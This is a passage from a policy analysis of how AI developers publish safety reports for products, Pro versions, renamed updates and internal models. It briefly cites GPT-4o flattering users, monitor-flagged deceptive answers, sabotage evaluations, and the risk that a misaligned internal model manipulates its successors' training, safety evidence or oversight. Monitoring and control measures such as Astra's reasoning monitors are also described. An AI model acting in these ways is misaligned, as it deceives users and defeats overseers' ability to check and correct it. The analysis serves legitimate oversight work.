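One success in ten attempts is too little data for a reliable estimate, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts. Still, a developer that had tested only single attempts would have a poor idea of what its product could do.

Both rules work less well when someone other than the developer adds the tools. A customer could use the developer's online service to build the same agent around Alder without changing the model or telling the developer. The developer would have to foresee this in its first assessment or discover it by monitoring use.

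OpenAI has documented its agents in different ways. It published a separate system card, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for a product that combined web research, a visual browser and a terminal, although it also called that product a new model. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. It described them in an appendix to Astra's existing system card, according to the card's list of changes (OpenAI, 2026).

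### Deep Research and its late system card

OpenAI released Deep Research to Pro subscribers at the start of February 2025, days after promising to speed up its releases in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek (AIwire, *OpenAI's New Research-Focused AI Agent and Altman's Open Source Revelation*, 2025). OpenAI did not publish a system card at the time. The product ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released as a standalone model.

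OpenAI had trained this version further on browsing tasks, so its weights had changed. But much of the dispute was about whether a tool built on an already assessed model needed its own public report.

The blogger Zvi asked OpenAI for an explanation and published the reply in *We're in Deep Research*. OpenAI said it had tested the early o3 and rated it "Medium" risk, had run additional tests on the risks of browsing, and would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. Zvi also learned that OpenAI tested a model before even a limited release, but considered itself bound to publish the results only when Plus subscribers, free users or software developers got access.

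Zvi objected that anyone could pay $200, so the release was not very limited with respect to the worst risks. He thought the delay went against the spirit of the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House and in Seoul, which called for safety information on significant new public models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed that releasing products in stages has value but wrote that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

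The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) appeared on February 25, the day Plus subscribers got access. OpenAI had kept its promise, and the card supports its statement that it tested the product before launch. It also did more testing between the two releases. But the card revealed that this was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity, and Pro subscribers and the public could have used that information three weeks earlier. The price limited how many people could use the product, but it would hardly have stopped a determined attacker.

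California's law would now forbid such a gap if the product counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model, because the report is due by the time of release. A developer could still argue that a new tool built on the same weights is neither a new model nor a substantially modified one.

### Which high-compute products had their own safety report?

OpenAI's Pro versions are a clearer case, since the company says they use the same underlying model as the standard versions. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3. Brundage replied that companies publish "system" cards because safety depends on more than the model. He thought that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should say so.

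OpenAI gave a fuller explanation for GPT-5. It called the base model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat those tests on Pro. But it ran its biology tests on Pro, because the base model was near the "High" danger level and extra computation could raise some scores.

GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had no published safety results of their own, according to Parv Mahajan and a co-author in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). They discovered this after accidentally running a set of biology research tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of a cheaper model, which cost them $6,000 and produced unexpectedly high scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces only the Thinking version, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro the same day.

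Mahajan and the co-author later corrected their post. They had not known about the earlier disputes, and they accepted that the Pro versions were probably the same models with more computation. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They still complained, fairly, that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested the Pro versions privately or decided it didn't need to.

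Google published a separate model card for its first high-compute product, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had led Google to review Deep Think under its safety framework. The review found early-warning signs concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think was a variant of the model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it may have differed from earlier models in more than the amount of computation.

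In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it would give safety testers access to the next version before subscribers got it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the updated product's results on scientific benchmarks.

| Product | Safety results published for the product itself | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (2025) | None | It uses the same underlying model as o3 |
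| GPT-5 Pro version (August 2025) | Biology tests | Other results for the base model are "strong proxies" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Its own model card, with a safety review | It differs exceptionally from earlier models |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | None that Mahajan and the co-author could find | No specific explanation known |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | None that Mahajan and the co-author could find | No specific explanation known |
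| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Selected tests, in the base model's card | Separate tests where the setting could materially affect risk |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated February 2026) | Unclear | Safety testers would get access before subscribers |

OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.5 Pro is a sensible compromise, because repeating every test would waste effort where more computation makes little difference. But the company has to predict where more computation will matter, and it has not always published anything that would let outsiders check those predictions.

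### Can the first tests allow for later tools?

In OpenAI's defense, a commenter on Mahajan's post suggests that if the first tests show a model is safe even when a malicious user builds the best possible software around it, any product that only adds such software must be safe too. OpenAI aims for tests of roughly this kind. Under its framework, testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds (software that plans and manages the model's work) available at the time. Testers should also try fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to publish the weights.

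The defense works if the first tests used at least as much computation as the new version does, and equally good tools. For example, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached the "Critical" level in hacking by having it search for flaws in widely used software over several days, with many searches in parallel. A Pro version that runs for half an hour probably adds little capability beyond what that test covered.

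It also works if the developer already treats the model as high-risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology with or without the extra computation, so a better score from the Pro version would not have changed the safeguards unless it reached the next level. Users can also partly recreate a Pro version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so a developer that sells the ordinary model should have accounted for this from the start.

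The defense is much weaker when scores are close to a danger level or still rising at the end of the test, as they were in the UK institute's hacking tests. A developer could publish the limits of its tests, including the tools and the number of tokens and attempts, so that outsiders can see when a product exceeds those limits and needs new tests.

Even a thorough first test can become outdated when new tools are invented, because OpenAI's testers can use only the best scaffolds that exist at the time. This matters most when a danger level depends on tools. OpenAI defines one form of Critical hacking ability in terms of a "tool-augmented model", and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". When OpenAI finds that a model falls short of this level, the finding may hold only for the tools its testers had.

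New tools can arrive soon after a model is tested. OpenAI published the system card for a smaller model, o3-mini, two days before it launched Deep Research. Zvi noted that the company did not seem to have considered what someone could do with both, and he wanted all later tests to include Deep Research.

A safety margin gives some protection, but the developer has to guess how much future tools will add to a model's capabilities. Anthropic could not establish such a margin with confidence even for growth in effective compute. Regular reassessment is more reliable. OpenAI promises to watch for better techniques and reassess "as needed", but sets no deadline. The European code's six-month review should catch more, because new tools change a model's affordances, so the exception for unchanged models does not apply.

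Reassessment helps only if the developer can still act on the result. The developer can remove a tool, restore a usage limit or withdraw an online model, but it can't recall published weights. Models with published weights therefore need a much wider safety margin in their first tests.

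## What happens when a model's name hides what has changed?

Before any law required safety reports, the leading AI companies promised governments to publish them. The promises covered only new and important models, and each company decided which of its releases qualified. Companies have since used labels such as "experimental" to explain why a release did not need a report, or did not need one yet. They have also changed a model's weights without changing its name, so their published test results described a version customers were not using.

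### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. In the full text, which OpenAI republished, they promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A model is in scope only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", for example if it is more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

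The word "current" could mean July 2023 or the day a model is released. Under the first reading, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals, and almost every leading model since then is in scope. Under the second, the threshold rises with each advance, and only a model that beats all others needs a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models, which is compatible with both readings.

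A second group of companies accepted a revised list that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The change matters most for a developer that trails the leaders. If the July threshold rises over time, such a developer never has to report, because none of its models is the industry's best. Under the September wording, it must report on each new model that beats its own previous best.

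The companies intended both lists to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California and the EU now have such rules, so a company could argue that its White House commitments have lapsed.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a further set of promises at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government (2024) added more signatories the following February. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open about how they do so, to explain what part governments and other outsiders play, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

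The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They therefore cover a model that equals the best, whereas the White House text covers only models that are better. Neither text sets a deadline for reports.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on April 14, 2025, and said it outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. The company did not publish a system card, and a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate one because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

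According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. That argument is good if the White House bar rises over time. If the bar stayed at GPT-4's level, GPT-4.1 was probably in scope, since it improved on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Under the Seoul definition, the answer depends on which abilities are compared, because a model can match the best models at coding but trail them at mathematics.

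Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing the safety testing a company has done, but acknowledged that they are voluntary. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

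Woodside judged the model by how much it had improved, while OpenAI judged it by how it ranked. Ranking has some merit as a test, because a weaker model may add little to what an attacker can do if a more capable one is already on sale. But that holds only if the weaker model's safeguards are at least as good and it isn't better at some particular dangerous task. GPT-4.1 was also faster and more efficient, and a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money.

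The day after the launch, OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The framework requires automated tests for every new frontier model, among other releases, so a company's choice of label can affect its testing as well as its paperwork.

In May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version to all users. It also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' results on safety benchmarks. In McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke explains that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with the model, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". Outsiders can check the first two criteria more easily than whether a model is "frontier". The hub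 partly made up for the missing system card, which would normally also explain how the company judged the most severe risks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "experimental" release

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could not claim that it had released a better model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within the scope of the White House commitments. Google published no safety results with the model. On April 2, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested it before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

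The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a different kind of reason, saying the release was "experimental". According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google gives people limited access to such a model, improves it using their feedback, then publishes a model card at the production launch. The policy has some logic, since a report on a version that will soon change may quickly be out of date. But access to this model was not limited. Google had released it days earlier to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Even Google's current exception for low-risk releases would hardly cover that, since the example it gives is a release to a small number of trusted testers.

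Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, when it was already calling the model a "Preview". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a campaign group, describes the Preview as essentially the same as the experimental model. If that is right, Google published the card because of a new label on a nearly unchanged model. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with specific test results. They showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, information the public could have had a month earlier.

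That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside bodies tested each release and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Its statements to Nolan and TIME did not address the proposed definition of deployment.

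The complaint about lateness is fairly weak because the Seoul text sets no deadline. Even PauseAI says only that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI does allege an explicit violation of a different promise, to explain how outsiders are involved. That charge has better support, because Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's direct questions about government testing and mentioned outside testers in its April 28 document without naming them.

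In August, Google told TIME that these testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the UK institute the model only after releasing it. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so the late access is not clearly a breach, but it came too late for the institute to influence the decision to release the model.

The commitments would apply to the two models as follows.

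| Commitment | Standard of comparison | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023, if "current" means that month | GPT-4 and its rivals at the time | Probably covered | Covered |
| White House, July 2023, if "current" means the day of release | The industry's best model | Not covered | Almost certainly covered |
| White House, September 2023 (for other companies) | The company's own best model | Not covered, on OpenAI's account | Covered |
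| Seoul, May 2024 | "The most advanced models" | Arguable | Covered |

California's SB 53 now sets a deadline, the time of release, but a company could still try to avoid it by labeling a public trial "experimental". The law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. That argument would be hard to sustain for a free product with hundreds of millions of users.

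A company can also fail to publish a safety report when no one disputes a model's label. OpenAI went three weeks without publishing one for Deep Research. xAI, another Seoul signatory, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report on it by late August, according to TIME.

### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024, and published a system card for it the same day. On some tests, o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the version it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse. An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model.

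In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi objected that OpenAI had presented a weaker model's results as o1's in a document meant to show whether o1 was safe to release. On December 11, he asked the company which results described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

In a passage added to the card on December 19, OpenAI (2024) said it had run its severe-risk tests and outside red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behavior) on a "near-final" checkpoint. It had tested the December 5 release for more ordinary problems, such as answering requests it should refuse. Zvi was therefore right about the severe-risk tests but wrong to assume that the refusal results also came from the earlier checkpoint. Before OpenAI added the passage, even a careful reader could not tell which results came from which version.

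OpenAI thought the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the last round of post-training had made only incremental improvements, such as following instructions and output formats better.

But following instructions matters a lot in tests of dangerous abilities. METR, one of the outside testers, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. Training that made o1 better at following instructions could have removed some of these failures and raised its score without teaching it anything new about hacking. Tests of the near-final model may therefore have understated what the released model could do.

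This probably did not change the decision to release o1. OpenAI had rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Its framework at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium or below. Zvi thought o1 might deserve a Medium rating in more areas, but would have been surprised by a High one. He worried more that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to miss that a future model deserved a High rating.

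A footnote in the revised card shows that the card does not cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17, two days before the company added the explanation.

OpenAI was clearer the following month. In the o3-mini system card, it states that it ran the red teaming and two persuasion tests on a near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations on the model it launched. It also explains why it considered the earlier results still valid. Readers who disagree can see which results depend on that judgment.

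### GPT-4o, an update under an old name

OpenAI published no system card for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, although the update had passed the company's usual checks. It did well in offline evaluations, which OpenAI says use fixed sets of questions to measure things like mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

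*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI asked its expert testers to focus on tone and style and did not specifically mention flattery. Some testers sensed a problem, but the company trusted the favorable numbers instead.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, then judged it partly by how users reacted. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both measures.

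Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took about 24 hours once OpenAI decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update. That is quick, but 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of a faulty update can affect many users.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a summary of the company's review, lists several of the changes:

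- Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the measurements look good.
- Some users may try an "alpha" version before release and give feedback.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.

OpenAI also said it would announce updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and would treat personal advice as a larger part of its safety work.

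The first change addresses the fault most directly because it lets a tester's doubts outweigh a good score. An alpha trial would help less if the volunteers also liked being flattered. These checks have an advantage over the White House and Seoul commitments because they apply whether or not OpenAI considers an update a new model. But they are internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's objection has ever stopped a release.

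### Version numbers and baselines

OpenAI has since documented some smaller releases by adding to an older system card. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, received a new number but no full system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new results for ordinary safety tests and refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards.

The addendum covers severe risks in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High risk in biology and chemistry. It said tests of near-final checkpoints indicated no plausible chance of a High rating for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but it did not publish the scores.

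The addendum compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, dated August 15 and October 3. The new model beat the August version on every test of disallowed content, but did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. Both earlier versions were called GPT-5 Instant, so whether GPT-5.1 Instant was safer than GPT-5 Instant depends on which version is meant. If OpenAI had shown only the August figures, readers would not have seen the decline.

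In March 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, although there were a GPT-5.3 Instant and a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. On one set of tests of the ability to sabotage a task, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 0.56, about the same as GPT-5.2 but well below GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 0.88. A rule requiring developers to compare each model with "the previous version" would have to specify which model that is.

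OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. This lets users compare the new model with the one they have now, but it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests at launch, later updates lower the figure to 95%, and its successor also refuses 95%. The successor's card would show no change, although the refusal rate had fallen by three points since the last card.

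Models with the same number can also have different danger ratings. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Twelve days after publishing that model's card, the company added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, which it rates below High in every category.

For biology, OpenAI compared the mini model with GPT-5 from the previous year. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High out of precaution but now believes GPT-5 never reached that level, mainly because of a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed a set of virology procedures, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

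GPT-5.4 mini scored lower than GPT-5 on three of OpenAI's four automated biology tests. Counting its refusals as correct answers, which is the cautious approach, puts it ahead of GPT-5 on three of the four. OpenAI gave more weight to the laboratory trial, which is defensible because the trial measured what people could do with the models' help. But GPT-5 became available only partway through, and GPT-5.4 mini was not part of the trial.

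Still, the appendix is much more than OpenAI published for GPT-4.1, which was not the company's most capable model either. OpenAI revised the same card again on April 24, updating a section on monitoring the model's reasoning. Anyone citing "the GPT-5.4 card" may therefore need to give the card's date as well as the model.

### Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Most outsiders can reach a closed model only through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. They can check for changes by sending the same prompts on different days and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers are partly random, one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, so researchers need many answers and a statistical test.

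*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, so the drop does not necessarily show a loss of programming ability.

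*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the distribution of a model's answers instead of its scores. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as quantization or fine-tuning about 77% of the time. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers could run those weights themselves for comparison, but outsiders testing a closed model have only the answers saved before the change.

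Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The technique doesn't work if the company withholds the probabilities.

None of these tests shows whether a change is dangerous. A sensitive test may flag a harmless change, while a change in rare behavior can be very hard to find. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

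n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests falls from 95% to 90%, about 430 answers from each version are enough to detect the change. In the o1 card, OpenAI reports that an automated monitor flagged 0.17% of answers as deceptive. An outsider would need about 14,000 answers from each version to detect a doubling of that rate. The monitor also read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers.

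A company may also answer requests with a different model from the one the customer chose. If OpenAI's systems flagged a user of GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious hacking activity, they could switch that user to a less capable model. OpenAI ended this practice with GPT-5.4. The safeguard was sensible, but an outside researcher testing the model's hacking ability might have triggered it and measured the weaker model by mistake.

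### What a dated snapshot can and cannot fix

Dated snapshots protected some customers from the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI rolled it out in ChatGPT, so a developer who had chosen an earlier dated version through the API would not have received it. Snapshots also help researchers. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI offered both under dated names.

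People who use ChatGPT usually can't choose a snapshot. A snapshot's date also identifies only the weights, so the company can still change the system prompt, filters or tools around them. Companies eventually withdraw snapshots too, and outsiders can then no longer repeat a comparison or check a published score.

Customers must also trust that the company is serving the weights it names. If the model is open, they can run the published weights and compare the outputs with the company's, using a test like Gao and colleagues'. Customers of a closed model can only check whether its answers still resemble ones they saved earlier, which would not reveal a substitution made before they began saving answers.

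A date in a model's name also doesn't show that anyone has tested that version. OpenAI sold the improved o1 to developers as o1-2024-12-17, a name that identifies the weights precisely, but the system card excludes that version and so reports no tests on those weights. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes identifiers that change when a system does, which would reveal such updates but wouldn't ensure that anyone tests them. A company could do more by listing, for each snapshot, which safety tests it ran on those exact weights and which results it carried over from another checkpoint.

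## Do models that are never released count?

Most safety rules take effect at release, so they don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Outsiders can't send questions to such a model, as they could to a released model that was changed without a new name, and they may not know it exists. A few rules do cover unreleased models, and several proposals from late 2026 would limit how soon a company may use a new model for its own research.

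### Why internal use matters

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could create unacceptable risks through misuse or misalignment, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. A test due only at release comes too late to address these risks, so METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

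Internal use matters more when the model helps build other models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warns that a misaligned model used widely inside an AI company could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence used to judge their safety. Suppose the developer of the fictional model Alder never sells Alder's successor, but has it write the software that trains and tests a smaller model for sale. A release-based rule would require tests of only the smaller model, and the developer might run those tests with software written by the untested successor.

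A company's internal models can be substantially more capable than its public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on Anthropic's capability index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if small research teams had access earlier.

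Holding a model back from the public can widen this gap. By July, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from general release for four months. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which AI Futures Notes published that month, argues against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can keep using the model to make further progress while outsiders have little chance to study it.

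Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Duties triggered by release would then apply before a model could help build the next one. But a company with a model that was dangerously good at hacking would have to either release it or not use it for internal research. Brinton also concedes that the rule would not slow AI development enough on its own.

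### Which rules reach an internal model?

Anthropic's policy explicitly requires its regular Risk Reports to cover an internal model if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has analyzed publicly.

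Anthropic compares risks for internal models, while its early analysis of a public model depends on whether the model is significantly more capable. An internal model that became more deceptive but no more capable could need an analysis. But the internal rule leaves out chemical and biological weapons, presumably because Anthropic assumes that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. That is reasonable unless somebody steals the weights.

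The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model is first used, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Staff can keep using the model while the company writes its analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to use such models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The policy doesn't define "fully autonomous" research, so a company whose staff approved every experiment might say the phrase didn't apply, even if models wrote nearly all the code.

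OpenAI's voluntary framework requires models at the "High" danger level to have adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The company's separate framework for legal compliance covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal ones. For internal models, it covers only risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

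That wording looks narrower than the wording of California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evasion of oversight as one example. The law defines a frontier model by its training compute, so an unreleased model can qualify. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing.

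Because this duty recurs, nobody has to decide whether a model is new. If Alder's developer kept the updated version for its own staff, it would not have to publish the report that California requires at release. But the updated Alder would still be a frontier model, so the developer's next summary would have to include any assessment of the model's internal use. The public would not see that summary, because the law exempts it from disclosure under the state's public records act. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has made.

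The law is less clear in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says the duties also don't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

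A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties before the sale, including notifying the European Commission and assessing the model's risks. A company that never meant to sell the model could argue that it had none of these duties.

Under the Commission's definition of a model, an unreleased update to Alder still counts as Alder, so if the original is on sale in the EU, the developer's continuing duties arguably cover the update. The successor is a separate model, so the developer could more easily claim the exemption for it if it were used only for research, even though the successor is likely to be more capable than the update.

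### How OpenAI handled Astra before release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company applied its rules to an unreleased model. The night before, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

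Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can alert a security team, which reviews and interrupts dangerous activity.

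These measures applied to Astra as a whole, so nobody had to establish which checkpoint was the first dangerous one. Engineers could not escape the controls by training the model a little further and calling the result a new version. However, early, weak checkpoints of a dangerous model may get the same expensive protection as the finished one.

Such a rule also depends on who decides which models belong to the family. In November, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) linked to a report that OpenAI had listed eight variants of GPT-6.2 under the names Astra and Sol. A rule that covered only "Astra" would leave unclear whether the Sol variants needed the same controls. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in August by also applying stricter security to "higher-capability models" in general.

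OpenAI changed its development rules further over the following months. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company had paused its largest reinforcement learning run and had not said when it would resume. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements for safe development varied with the level of risk. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and its leaders said the company lost some of its competitive position as a result. By November, it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

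A developer that reviews a model before each new group gets access doesn't have to decide whether the model is new. This works less well if the model improves after staff already have it. For example, OpenAI could approve a checkpoint for staff use in January and replace it with a far stronger one in March. If the company treated the replacement as an update to an approved model, the March version might not get its own review.

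### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles. One is a set of "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Under the proposed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

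Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Under this wording, Anthropic can still use the model immediately for other purposes, such as safety research.

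Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and would rather stop development altogether. Even if AI went through six more generations before reaching a critical level, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. The actual delay could be shorter, because a company can keep working with its previous model during each wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tried to estimate the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The simulated delays were small because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly weaker. This explanation is plausible, but the figures depend on a forecast of a kind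 of AI progress that nobody has yet observed.

Even a wait that hardly slows progress can give testers time to find a fault in a model before it influences its successor. A 14-day wait includes ten working days, half of the 20 that are appropriate for most full evaluations under the European code of practice. A 60-day wait would leave time for a full evaluation and some repairs.

The two waits also apply to different models. A model that was one point better than Anthropic's previous best might advance the frontier without being much stronger, so the 14-day wait would cover it but the longer one might not. The 14-day promise also leaves open whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the industry's. If it is the industry's, Anthropic could skip the wait for a model that was its own best but no better than a rival's.

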